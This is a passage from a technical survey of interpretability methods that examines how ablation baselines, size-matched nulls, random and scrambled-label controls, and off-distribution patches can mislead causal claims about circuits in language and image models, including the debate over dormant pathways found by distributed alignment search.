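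Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the network recall facts about a subject as the network processes the subject's last token, and that attention later carries the result to the end of the prompt. They also reported that the results held under different noise settings.

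Zhang and Nanda's results with swapped subjects cast doubt on this conclusion but do not refute it. Zhang and Nanda do not claim that the noise results are illusory. Noise may have produced part of the peak by disturbing the network, but the two contrasts also remove different information. Replacing "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum" changes only what distinguishes the two, so the network still receives the name of a famous European landmark. Noise can also remove the information that the two landmarks share. Middle MLP layers that help the network recognise a landmark would then show a large effect with noise and a small one with swapping, even if noise did no other damage. One way to distinguish these explanations would be to try increasingly different subjects, from another landmark to a person or a games console, and see whether the peak grows.

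Restoring several layers at once also makes the peak look sharper. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) notes that this is common practice in causal tracing. Using noise and windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers, Zhang and Nanda found peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sum of the single-layer effects. When they restored layers one at a time, they found only a weak peak at layer 15.

Several later studies repeated the tracing with noise, so they show how general the pattern is, not whether noise creates it. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) found that traces for individual facts were less stable than the averages suggest. Many had no clear division between early MLP effects and late attention effects, and the division did not hold on a grammatical task, determiner-noun agreement.

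Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, traced facts in 17 models. GPT and LLaMA models showed the early MLP pattern, but in Qwen and DeepSeek models the largest early effects were in attention. (The DeepSeek model they present in detail is a distilled version based on Qwen, so it is hardly independent evidence.) In a second test, they restored the clean state but kept the early attention layers in their noisy state. The Qwen and DeepSeek results barely changed, which suggests that attention was not needed. Choe and colleagues decided that this test had failed to suppress attention properly and turned to a third, zeroing the updates from five consecutive layers, which again pointed to attention. They may be right, but zero ablation also has problems, and they kept their hypothesis by rejecting an auxiliary assumption of the test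 whose result contradicted it.

Other evidence for an early MLP site does not depend on noise. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied four models that fill in masked words instead of generating text from left to right. Tracing with noise identified the early MLP site and the late attention site in all four. A gradient-based measure identified the same early site, and knocking out MLP layers confirmed it. Geva and colleagues reached a related conclusion in 2023 by blocking attention between positions and reading out intermediate states. According to the summary in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024), they found that MLP layers add attributes to the subject's representation before attention extracts the requested one.

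Several methods therefore support the broad claim that MLP layers are important for processing the subject, at least outside the Qwen family. The narrower claim that a fact is retrieved at a sharp peak in the middle layers depends much more on the use of noise and wide windows.

### Whether the ablation determines the task

Different contrasts may reveal different circuits. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) argues that a set of prompts alone does not define a right circuit. The researcher also has to specify the ablation, because it partly determines the task.

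Their clearest example is a tiny transformer compiled from a program, so its algorithm is fully known. At each position it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection, from the input to an attention head, gives that head the token positions, which are the same in every input of a given length. Resampling therefore replaces the position information with an identical copy, and the connection seems unnecessary. Zero ablation destroys the information, and the connection becomes essential. Whether it belongs to the circuit depends on whether working out positions counts as part of the task.

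This had already distorted a comparison of search methods. Conmy and colleagues, who developed the ACDC method, had tested three methods on compiled networks. Their answer key listed the connections needed under zero ablation, but the methods searched with resampling or an approximation to it, and all three seemed to miss parts of the circuit. When Miller and colleagues changed the key to match resampling and had all the methods search over connections, all three recovered the circuits perfectly.

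A commenter on the forum version of *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* objected that a sufficiently clear question does have a right ablation. The commenter's example was that someone who wants to know how to reproduce a behaviour from scratch should use zero ablation. Someone who was evidently one of the paper's authors replied that they agreed and had meant exactly this. No baseline is correct for a set of prompts in general, but a clear question rules out many baselines.

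For IOI, the paper recommended zero ablation for a circuit that includes deciding to output a name, and mean ablation for one that takes this decision as given. Another commenter objected that a mean over web text should work as well as zero for the wider circuit, and that "mean ablation" is underspecified unless one names the data. The reply conceded that the wording had been imprecise.

Researchers have to state how they took the average as well as which text went into it, so "a mean over web text" is an incomplete description. In the compiled network, an average taken separately at each position would preserve the position information, while a single average over all positions would remove it.

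The commenters also discussed whether mean ablation is only a cheap substitute for resampling. Let x stand for the activations in the circuit, y for those outside it on a randomly chosen contrast input, and f for the network's output. One commenter proposed as the real target

E[ f(x, y) ]

which is the average output over all contrast inputs. Mean ablation computes f(x, E[y]), the output for the average activation. Resampling once computes f(x, y) for a single y. If f is linear in y, the mean gives the target exactly, but otherwise it may not. A single resampled activation can push the network towards one particular wrong answer, as an author pointed out in the thread. Averaging the outputs over many contrast inputs reduces that problem, at the cost of many more runs.

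A clear question determines which information the ablation should remove, but not which value should replace it. Zero, a web-text average and an optimised constant can all remove everything a component carries about the current input, but they do very different amounts of damage through spoofing. In the commenter's example, wanting to reproduce a behaviour from scratch is a good reason to remove the shared information, but it is no reason to think that zero is the right replacement.

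Some researchers have accepted that the contrast defines the task and chosen their contrasts accordingly. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, separates choosing an answer from finding the matching letter by using one contrast that changes the correct option's symbol and another that changes its content. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition that used the MIB benchmark, which assigns each prompt a fixed contrast so that all entries face the same test. This makes scores comparable, but it can't show that the fixed contrast suits a particular researcher's question.

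The choice of clean prompts raises the same difficulty. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) found that circuits change when the sentence template changes, and proposes defining a task as the set of inputs that engage the same circuit. It adds that nobody yet has a principled way to tell which templates engage the same circuit. The definition also risks being circular, because if a template that engages another circuit belongs by definition to another task, no new template can count against the claim that a circuit performs its task.

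Circuits that look different can still implement the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) kept a copying task fixed and varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. They extracted 75 circuits from five models and found that the circuits' structure differed between frequency bands. But connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and in all but the smallest model, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. As a check, they trained small transformers to follow two different rules depending on a cue, and the same tests detected the difference. So when a change of prompts produces a new circuit, running each circuit on the other's prompts is a better way to tell whether the mechanism has changed than comparing the circuits' connections.

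## Damage that any disturbance of the same size would cause

Assumption A3 is that an ablation does harm by removing what the component computed. Alternatively, the network may be fragile at that point, so that any change of the same size would do as much harm. Fragility only requires the replacement value to be far enough from the original, whereas spoofing requires it to carry misleading information.

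### The size-matched null

Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, test for fragility with a size-matched null, a control disturbance of the same size at the same place but without the content of the real one. MambaVision is a family of image classifiers. Some of its blocks use attention, and others use Mamba, a design that reads the patches of an image in order and keeps a running summary. Each patch has a vector, as each token does in a language model, and the entries of the vector are its channels. For each block, the procedure is:

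1. Record the block's output x on an image.
2. Work out the change that mean ablation would make to the stream, Δ = x̄ − x, where x̄ is the block's average output over 256 reference images.
3. Shuffle the channels of Δ, using the same permutation for every image and patch.
4. Run the network with x left in place and add the shuffled Δ at the same point.
5. Compare the two accuracies:

content effect = accuracy with the shuffled change − accuracy with the real ablation

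A positive content effect means that the real ablation did more harm. If Δ were (3, 0, −4), the shuffled version might be (0, −4, 3), which has the same length, 5, but a different direction. As a check, Kousar and Zia also used a null that flips the signs of randomly chosen channels, which could give (−3, 0, −4).

They ran the test on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and averaged the results over ten shuffles per block. They tested three sizes of MambaVision and two image classifiers that use attention without Mamba, Swin-T and DeiT-Small. All figures in the table except those in the last column are in percentage points of accuracy.

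| Network | Average damage from ablating one block | Range of content effects | Average content effect | Content share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T | 0.34 | −0.16 to +0.19 | −0.016 | 0.20 |
| MambaVision-S | 0.21 | −0.33 to +0.25 | −0.010 | 0.42 |
| MambaVision-B | 0.11 | −0.01 to +0.13 | +0.037 | 0.25 |
| Swin-T | 1.66 | −1.25 to +1.01 | +0.071 | 0.24 |
| DeiT-Small | 2.10 | −8.75 to +4.22 | −0.108 | 0.91 |

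In MambaVision-T, the average content effect has a 90 percent interval from −0.044 to +0.016 points, well within the margin of ±0.10 that Kousar and Zia had chosen, after a pilot, as too small to matter. Ablating the fifth of the 12 blocks lowered performance by 1.13 points, more than ablating any other block, so it would rank as the most important in an ordinary ablation study, but the shuffled change to the same block lowered performance by 1.29 points.

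The damage depended heavily on where the disturbance occurred. Ablating either of two blocks changed the stream by about the same relative amount, but one ablation caused a drop of 0.58 points and the other a drop of 0.08. The attention positions were more sensitive, but in each stage of MambaVision every Mamba block comes before every attention block, so the experiment can't separate the effect of block type from that of depth.

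### What the comparison networks show

MambaVision's near-zero content effects mean little unless the test detects content in another network, because a test that could never detect content would give the same result. The test does find content effects in DeiT-Small and Swin-T. Ablating DeiT-Small's second layer caused a loss of 9.7 points, compared with 5.4 for the null, a content effect of 4.2 points. The largest positive effect in Swin-T was 1.0 point. The averages alone would have hidden this, since DeiT-Small's is only −0.108 because its large positive and negative effects nearly cancel.

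The negative effects show that the null can itself cause special harm. In DeiT-Small's first layer, the real ablation caused a drop of 1.4 points and the shuffled change caused a drop of 10.1. Shuffling can move large values into channels that normally hold small ones, which may be worse for the network than losing the layer's output. A null that is too damaging would hide a real content effect. Flipping signs avoids this problem because every channel keeps its magnitude, and in MambaVision-T it gave nearly the same average content effect, −0.005. But it leaves the change as it was in about half the channels, so it is a weaker control.

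MambaVision's small total damage limits the conclusion further. A block whose removal costs 0.1 points can't have a content effect of +1, whatever it computes. Kousar and Zia therefore also scale the effects by the damage:

content share = √( sum of squared content effects / sum of squared damages )

with a correction for sampling noise. By this measure MambaVision-T, at 0.20, is close to Swin-T, at 0.24. The Mamba network is unusual mainly in how little it suffers from losing one block, and much less in how that damage divides between content and fragility.

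DeiT-Small's share is far higher, at 0.91, but squaring counts a block as evidence of content even if the null did more harm there. Most of the total comes from the first layer, and without that layer the share falls to about 0.46.

A block with a small content effect may still compute something useful. Removing all the blocks of one type did far more harm than applying size-matched nulls to the same blocks. Content effects also appeared on degraded images. When Kousar and Zia added random noise to the photographs, ablating the first Mamba block did 4.1 points more damage than its null, compared with only 0.08 points on clean images.

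The measured effect also depends on the number of shuffles. The content effect for the first block of Swin-T was +1.65 points with one shuffle and +0.32 with ten. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a paper on statistical standards for the field, points out that a valid test doesn't need many draws. With B random draws, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), which is below 0.05 for 20 draws.

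Replacement values also differ in how far they move an activation. Resampling substitutes a random activation, which typically moves the original √2 times as far as mean ablation does. Some of the extra harm from resampling may therefore come from the larger disturbance and not from spoofing.

### Other controls

Researchers also use controls that are easier to build, or that suit experiments on a single direction in the network's activity. Each control addresses a different rival explanation.

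| Control | Rival explanation it tests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The ablation's own change, shuffled or with signs flipped | Any change of this size at this place does the same harm | The network may be more sensitive in the directions the component writes in |
| A random direction of equal length | Any direction has the same effect | Arbitrary directions may have unusually little effect |
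| A random direction that varies as real activations do | Any direction of ordinary activity has the same effect | The fitting procedure may favour influential directions |
| An equal number of random components | Losing any components does the same harm | The chosen ones may have larger outputs or lie in more fragile places |
| A direction fitted with scrambled labels | The fitting procedure gives an effective direction whatever the labels | The scrambled direction may still resemble the real one |

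### Random directions

An activation vector in GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, but real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. A direction chosen uniformly at random usually has little overlap with those high-variance directions, so it can be a poor control.

Earlier work on sparse autoencoders, which approximate an activation as a combination of a few learned directions, found that replacing an activation with its reconstruction changed GPT-2 small's output much more than a random change of the same size. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) instead took the random direction from the difference between two artificial activations with the same pattern of variation as real ones. Most of the excess disappeared with this control, although the results varied between layers.

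Two changes of equal length can also be very different doses. For a small push of strength c along a direction v, the resulting KL divergence is roughly

KL ≈ ½ c² vᵀFv

where F is a matrix that describes how sensitive the output is to changes in each direction. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, therefore adjust c until every direction changes the output on unrelated prompts by the same amount. Their experiments concern steering, in which a researcher adds a direction to the activations to change a model's behaviour. The problem of attribution is the same as in ablation.

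A single random direction may have an effect of its own, so it is not enough as a control. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) reports a steering experiment on an OLMo language model in which the random control direction lowered the targeted behaviour by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at the two highest strengths. The real direction still differed from the control by 18 to 34 points.

### Random components

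Nur'aini and colleagues ablated random heads to control for the number of components ablated. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) applies this kind of control more fully to GPT-2 small. The model has to copy a word, for instance by continuing "w1 w2 w3 w4. w1 w2 w3" with "w4". Huang chose the five heads whose zero ablation most lowered the log-probability of the right word, then tested them on new examples. The average drop was 0.412, compared with 0.029 for five random heads and 0.051 for random heads from the same layers. None of the 1,000 draws of either control reached 0.412.

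This rules out the explanation that ablating any five heads would cause the same harm, but not general disruption, because four of the five heads are in the first two layers and may supply something that every later computation needs. To check for this, Huang ablated the same heads on arithmetic problems. The harm to copying exceeded the harm to arithmetic by 0.139 (p = 0.078, compared with ablating random heads). In a larger rerun, the difference was 0.056 (p = 0.274). The heads clearly matter for copying, but the evidence that they matter more for copying than for other tasks is weak.

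Drawing controls from the same layers as the ablated components is important when a few layers dominate. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, removed the six attention layers of a small Qwen model that mixes attention with an alternative that needs less computation. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 7.6 to 625. Removing six random layers raised it to 41,154 on average, but that average is high because one of the five random draws included the first layer and gave 204,370. The other four averaged 350, less than the 625 from removing the attention layers, so the overall average understates how much the attention layers matter.

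Accuracy was no help, because it fell to about the same low level, near chance, whichever layers Borobia and colleagues removed.

*Thought Anchors* (2025), a study of reasoning models, uses a control that ablates the same number of heads in each layer, but picks them at random. This is difficult with large sets. When 512 heads were chosen for ablation, they made up more than half of the heads in some late layers, so the control set had to include some of them.

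Comparing heads from the same layer does not control for the size of the disturbance, because two heads in one layer can write vectors of very different lengths. Ablating the head that writes longer vectors will tend to cause more damage, even if neither head carries anything the task needs. Only a separate null for each head, built from the change made to that head's output, removes this difference.

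### Directions fitted with scrambled labels

Researchers often find a direction by fitting it to labelled examples. Refitting with scrambled labels shows how much of the effect comes from the procedure and the data alone.

In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) studied whether a model's explanation of its answer draws on what caused the answer. In the prompts, an expert endorsed a particular wrong option, which strongly influenced the models' choices. Eftekharizadeh fitted directions in Llama-3.2-3B that encode which option the expert had named, erased them and measured the change in the explanation's next-token probabilities. The effect was only 0.28 percent as large as that of changing the expert's choice in the prompt, but it was larger than the effect of erasing a random direction with realistic variation. Erasing directions fitted with scrambled labels reproduced 61 to 76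 percent of the effect, whereas the random control alone would have made it look specific to the expert's choice.

A scrambled direction can still resemble the real one, however. Luo and colleagues tested a steering direction computed by averaging the differences between paired activations. Their scrambled version randomly reverses the signs of the differences before averaging. If the differences all share a component u, the random signs mostly cancel it, but they cancel everything else at about the same rate. After the researchers scale the result back up to full strength, it may point largely along u or in the opposite direction.

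In Qwen3-14B, a quarter of the 320 directions from scrambled labels had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the real direction, where 1 means the same direction. Four of them, all with similarities above 0.8, did better than the real direction, which narrowly failed the test. The real direction had easily passed against random directions, whose similarity to it was always close to zero. Failing to beat scrambled labels is therefore ambiguous unless the researcher also reports how similar the directions are. The 61 to 76 percent that Eftekharizadeh found may partly reflect such similarity.

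Experimenters also need to check the sizes of the edits, because erasing a direction removes only the part of the activation that lies along it, and that part can differ between directions of equal length. In Llama-3.2-1B, the real direction passed Eftekharizadeh's test when its value was swapped instead of erased, but the swap changed the activation about three times as much as the scrambled control did and twelve times as much as the random one.

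Effects sometimes survive all these controls. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, compared steering directions in four language models with random directions, directions fitted to shuffled labels, and directions matched for their effect on unrelated output. The real directions did substantially better than all three.

### From image models to language models

Kousar and Zia restrict their claims to MambaVision, and its near-zero content effects are weak evidence about GPT-2 small, which has no Mamba blocks. DeiT-Small is more similar to GPT-2 small because it has 12 attention layers in a plain sequence. In DeiT-Small, the null damage was 56 percent of the real damage in the second layer and 39 percent in the third, and the two did not differ significantly from the sixth layer to the tenth. These percentages probably won't transfer, since they come from image classification and whole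 layers, while most circuit work ablates single heads. Shuffling may also be more disruptive in language models, many of which have a few channels with very large values.

Language models offer some direct evidence both for and against the idea that a disturbance's content matters as well as its size. Lee and Heimersheim found that moving an activation in GPT-2 small towards another real activation changed the output more than moving it equally far along the difference between two unrelated activations. Only the first move removes part of the original activation, so the effect depended on content as well as size. But *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) describes a pilot on a small reasoning model in which mean-ablating five "reasoning heads" lowered the score on a mathematics test from about 60 to about 50, and ablating five comparison heads lowered it by the same amount.

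For the IOI circuit, fragility is a more plausible rival explanation for the duplicate token heads than for the name movers. The name movers affect the logits directly, and a shuffled version of their change would not tend to favour Mary or John, so on average it should have little direct effect on the logit difference. The duplicate token heads are in layers 0 and 3, so their output passes through most of the network before it affects the answer. One of them, 0.10, is also among the five heads that Huang found important for copying but could not show to be specific to it. Size-matched nulls would be most useful for these early heads.

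## Right answers produced by pathways the model does not normally use

Assumption A4 is that the altered network does not reach its answer by a dormant pathway, a route that is inactive on ordinary text. Such a pathway can hide the effect of an ablation, and in activation patching it can also make a false hypothesis look true. Suppose a researcher believes that a component sends the name movers the position where the repeated name first appeared, and so predicts that patching in the opposite signal will change the answer from "Mary" to "John". If the answer changes, the result seems to confirm the belief, but the patch may have activated a dormant pathway.

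This is a particular worry when a patch puts the network off-distribution. Both noise in the input and patches made entirely of real activations can do that.

### Patches that leave the normal range

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, give a short geometric proof. Suppose a layer's activity consists of two numbers, and the activations for one class of input fill a disc of radius r. Measured from the centre, one activation is (r, 0) and another is (0, r), both on the edge. A patch that takes the first number from the first activation and the second number from the second gives (r, r). Its distance from the centre is

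√(r² + r²) = r√2

which is about 41 percent further out than the edge. Each number is within its usual range, but the two never occur together.

The same can happen with any convex region except a box whose sides are parallel to the axes, because only such a box contains every combination of allowed values. The proof shows only that some patches leave the disc. If a researcher picks both activations uniformly at random from the disc, about 9.5 percent of the patches land outside it. Patching an attention head is a larger version of the same operation, since it combines one head's output on one prompt with the other heads' outputs on another.

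To see how often this happens in practice, Grant and colleagues examined three methods in Llama language models. One adds the difference between two groups' average activations, one replaces an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and one is a version of distributed alignment search (explained in the section on dormant pathways below). They compared patched activations with natural ones by earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that the points in one set must move to match the other set. For all three methods, the distance between patched and natural activations was greater than the distance between two sets of natural activations. Grant and colleagues add that this difference alone does not invalidate the methods or the claims based on them.

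### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Some departures from the normal range can't affect the result. If the next layer multiplies an activation h by a matrix W, and v is a vector for which Wv = 0, then

W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh

so adding v changes nothing downstream. Grant and colleagues call such a divergence harmless to claims about what the layer computes. They call a divergence pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, or if it has a delayed effect that appears only in some contexts.

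They illustrate the pernicious kind with a network that reads four numbers and adds up the outputs of three units. Each unit outputs zero if its sum is negative:

unit 1 = 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5

unit 2 = h₂ − 0.5

unit 3 = h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄

A positive total means class A. The activations for class A are (1, 0, 1, 0), which activates unit 1, and (0, 1, 1, 0), which activates unit 2. Those for class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), which activate no units. Unit 3 is inactive on all four.

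To turn B into A, a researcher might add the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). For the first B activation, this gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). Units 1 and 2 output 0, unit 3 outputs 0.5, and the network answers A. The intervention works, but only through unit 3, which no natural input activates. If the researcher moves the patched activation to the nearest mixture of the two A activations, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the total falls to zero and the network no longer answers A.

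The same patch can have an effect that appears only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, and a context signal that favours it. With unit 3 active, the answer switches to C once the signal passes 0.75, a level too weak to produce C on any natural input. A researcher who tested the patch only in contexts with a weaker signal would miss the switch. Testing every context is impossible, so Grant and colleagues recommend reporting the divergence and testing the intervention in varied contexts.

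Whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim. If the claim is only that adding a certain vector makes the network answer A, it doesn't matter which unit produced the answer, but the result is misleading if the vector is claimed to represent what the network ordinarily uses to recognise A. Even adding a vector that W sends to zero can matter, because it changes the individual products in the sum, and some claims are about those products.

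### A direction that works through a dormant pathway

The strongest case for taking this problem seriously concerns patches that change only part of a component's activation. Researchers make such patches because a single component often carries several kinds of information. To patch along one direction, given by a vector v of length 1, they use

patched activation = h + (v·h′ − v·h)v

where h is the original activation and h′ is the activation on the other prompt. This changes how far the activation extends along v and leaves everything at right angles to v alone.

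Distributed alignment search (DAS) is a way to find v. The researcher writes down an algorithm that the network might be following, such as "find which position the repeated name occupied, then answer with the other name". The algorithm predicts how the answer should change when the position changes. DAS then adjusts v by gradient descent, with the network's weights fixed, so that patching along v produces the predicted answers as often as possible. The share of patches that do so is the interchange intervention accuracy. Any direction that gives the right answers scores well, regardless of which pathway produces them.

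Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how subspace activation patching can find the wrong subspace. Their toy network turns an input x into three numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third, which is x. The first number varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it is always zero but would change the output if it were not. The third passes x to the output.

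Suppose we now patch from input 5 into input 1 along the direction halfway between the first number and the second. The activation (1, 0, 1) becomes (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Patching the third number would have given the same output, but this patch leaves the third number unchanged. It works by using the difference between the inputs in the first number to change the second, which affects the output. Patching either of these two numbers alone would not have changed the output.

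Makelov and colleagues looked for the same thing in GPT-2 small, using the IOI task. They patched between sentences that differ only in the order of the names in the first clause, which changes where the repeated name first appears. The layer 8 MLP lies between the S-inhibition heads, which send this information, and the name movers, which receive it. However, Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from this MLP.

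| What was patched at the end of the sentence | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed to the other name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP in layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction that DAS found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without the part that later layers cannot read | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction that DAS found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
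| The same direction without the part that the name movers cannot read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A fall of more than 100 percent means the network came to favour the other name on average. Patching along the MLP direction removed almost half of the logit difference, although patching the whole MLP slightly increased it. Most of the direction's effect also depended on a part of it that does not affect the MLP's output. The MLP's 3,072 internal numbers feed into only 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 internal dimensions do not affect them. Makelov and colleagues tested the directions on new names, objects and sentence templates, so the search had not just fitted its training examples.

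The residual-stream direction behaves quite differently, and Wang and colleagues' results independently support this. In their formula for the S-inhibition heads, reversing only the position signal lowers the logit difference from 3.30 to −1.32, or by 140 percent. Patching this direction has almost exactly the same effect.

Makelov and colleagues expect misleading directions in most MLP layers that lie between two communicating components. Such a layer receives the signal through the residual stream, so one direction inside it will vary with the signal, and another can influence the component that reads the signal. Patching along a combination of the two lets the signal affect that component through the MLP. In layer 8, they found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's trained weights with random numbers, so finding such a direction is poor evidence that the layer learned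 to pass on the signal.

They found the same pattern with facts in GPT-2 XL. Patching along a DAS direction in an MLP could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome instead of Paris, but patching the whole MLP barely moved the scores of the two answers. They also showed that, in layers 20 to 35, patches along such directions nearly match a common method of editing facts through a small change to an MLP's weights. This would explain the finding in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that editing can succeed in layers where the fact does not seem to be stored. Using a dormant pathway is fine for editing, since the aim is to change the network, but it means that a successful edit does not show that the fact was stored where the edit was made.

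### The dispute over whether this is an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard the directions as real features of the geometry of the network's activations. Activations vary across inputs in many directions, and there is no reason why these should exclude directions that have no effect on the next layer. A good direction can therefore have a component that does not affect the next layer.

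Wu and colleagues support this with the toy network. The test for an illusion is to remove the unreadable part of a direction and see whether the effect survives. They apply it to the third number, which everyone agrees carries the signal, and calculate that only 20 percent of the effect survives, which would mean the test rejects the correct answer.

The 20 percent comes from leaving the remaining vector, (0, 0.4, 0.2), shorter than the length of 1 that the patching formula requires. Scaling it to length 1 gives a patched activation of (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, so the whole effect survives. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the loss larger, but it removes the loss. The misleading direction has the same readable part once rescaled, so it also passes. Their broader point still holds, but because the test can't distinguish good directions from bad ones in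 a network with a single output. The test is more informative in GPT-2's MLP, which has 768 outputs.

Wu and colleagues also question how strong the effects in GPT-2 are. An accuracy of 4.2 percent looks to them like a failure to find anything, because the model solves 91.6 percent of the examples and their own work often reaches accuracies around 85 percent. They add that the logit difference can fall by a large percentage when nothing important has changed. For example, it halves if the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. This can happen when the original difference is tiny, but here it averages about 3.5. A fall of 46.7 percent is therefore about 1.6, which divides the odds in favour of the right name by about five. A component that did this in normal operation would be an important part of the circuit.

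Wu and colleagues' criticism of the factual experiments is more damaging. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, a weakness the IOI experiment does not share. A direction that turns one particular answer into another may represent nothing more general than "give this answer", and many such directions probably exist. Wu and colleagues would instead train a direction on many facts and test it on others.

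Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI search and got accuracies of 70 percent in the residual stream and 4 percent in the MLP, nearly the same as in the original search. Both groups thus agree that the MLP contributes little to IOI on ordinary prompts, but they disagree about what to call a direction that has an effect only when patched.

Alternatively, the MLP direction may be part of the normal mechanism. The MLP might contain two signals that cancel, and the patch might change only one of them. Grant and colleagues give an example in which the output is h₁ − h₂ + (h₃ + h₄)/2 and h₁ always equals h₂ on ordinary inputs. The activation (1, 1, 1, 1) gives 1 and (3, 3, −1, −1) gives −1. Patching only h₂ from the second activation into the first gives (1, 3, 1, 1) and an output of −1. This looks like a successful transfer, although h₁ and h₂ together never affect the output on ordinary inputs.

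Makelov and colleagues concede that they can't rule out cancellation. They think it unlikely because it would have to occur in nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components, and because a direction with the same effect exists even when the weights are random. They also acknowledge that the distinction depends on treating an MLP layer as a natural unit. In the toy network, a change of coordinates makes the misleading direction look like the true one. Their evidence still counts against any claim that the layer 8 MLP passes on the place signal, since patching the whole layer doesn't reduce the logit difference. Patching the whole component is an easy check that would have exposed this case.

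### Alignments flexible enough to fit any algorithm

Standard DAS looks for straight directions, but some networks seem to encode information in more complicated ways, which is a reason to allow curved ones. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the search may use any reversible function to translate between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables, then under fairly weak conditions any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm with the same outputs.

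The main conditions are that different inputs produce different activations in each layer and that a suitable activation can produce any output. Roughly speaking, the first condition lets the translation recover the whole input from an activation and compute the algorithm's answer from it. The second lets the translation choose an activation that makes the network output that answer, so the network only passes on a result that the translation computed.

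Sutter and colleagues confirmed this in practice. Their flexible alignments reached 100 percent accuracy on IOI in language models with random weights. They also found good alignments in the smallest Pythia models, which can't do the task. Simpler alignments became sufficient as training progressed, so the complexity an alignment needs does carry some information about the network.

The proof does not cover linear alignments. But restricting the search to them assumes that the network encodes the relevant information linearly, and if it doesn't, the search may miss the real mechanism. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow. Linearity also doesn't guarantee that the model normally uses the mechanism found, since the misleading directions in GPT-2 are linear. A useful control is to run the same search on a network with random weights. If the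 alignment does equally well there, its success on the trained network is not evidence of anything that network has learned.

### Pathways planted on purpose

In an ordinary network, nobody knows which successful patches worked for the right reason, so it is hard to tell whether a warning sign is reliable. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solve this by adding dormant pathways to four language models (GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B). The two tasks were choosing a verb that agrees with its subject and choosing "he" or "she" after text such as "The king from Paris said that".

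Each planted unit computes

a = max(0, u·x − b)

where x is the input to a later MLP layer, u is a chosen direction and b is slightly higher than the largest value of u·x on any test prompt. The unit is therefore silent on every prompt and leaves the model's answers unchanged, but a patch that pushes x further along u can activate it. Liu and Chen could then switch the planted units off and repeat a successful patch. If the patch no longer produced the predicted answer, its success had depended on the wrong mechanism.

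They ran 1,405,500 interventions, including full patches, average differences and DAS, and tested whether various measures could identify the successes that came from the wrong mechanism. They scored each measure by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success above a randomly chosen genuine one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect measure scores 1.

The obvious measure is the patched activation's distance from natural ones. On the gender task, distance to the nearest natural activation, or to a flat surface fitted through its neighbours, scored between 0.21 and 0.46. Wrong-mechanism successes were usually closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. On verb agreement, the scores ranged from 0.20 to 0.62.

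Liu and Chen suggest that a small, normal-looking patch can be enough to trigger a planted pathway, whereas changing the answer through the real mechanism often takes a larger one. This may partly reflect their design, because they set the planted pathways' thresholds just above the normal range and gave the pathways strong effects. Natural dormant pathways might be harder to trigger. Even so, a small patch does not guarantee that the answer changed through a natural mechanism.

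This is a problem for existing safeguards. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a software library for studying the models that score answers during training, flags patches whose activations lie far from natural ones. It treats flagged patches with small effects as harmless and those with large effects as pernicious. Its distance measure, which accounts for some directions varying more than others, scored from 0.28 to 0.82 in Liu and Chen's tests. Effect size doesn't help much either, since a patch that works through the normal mechanism should also have a large effect.

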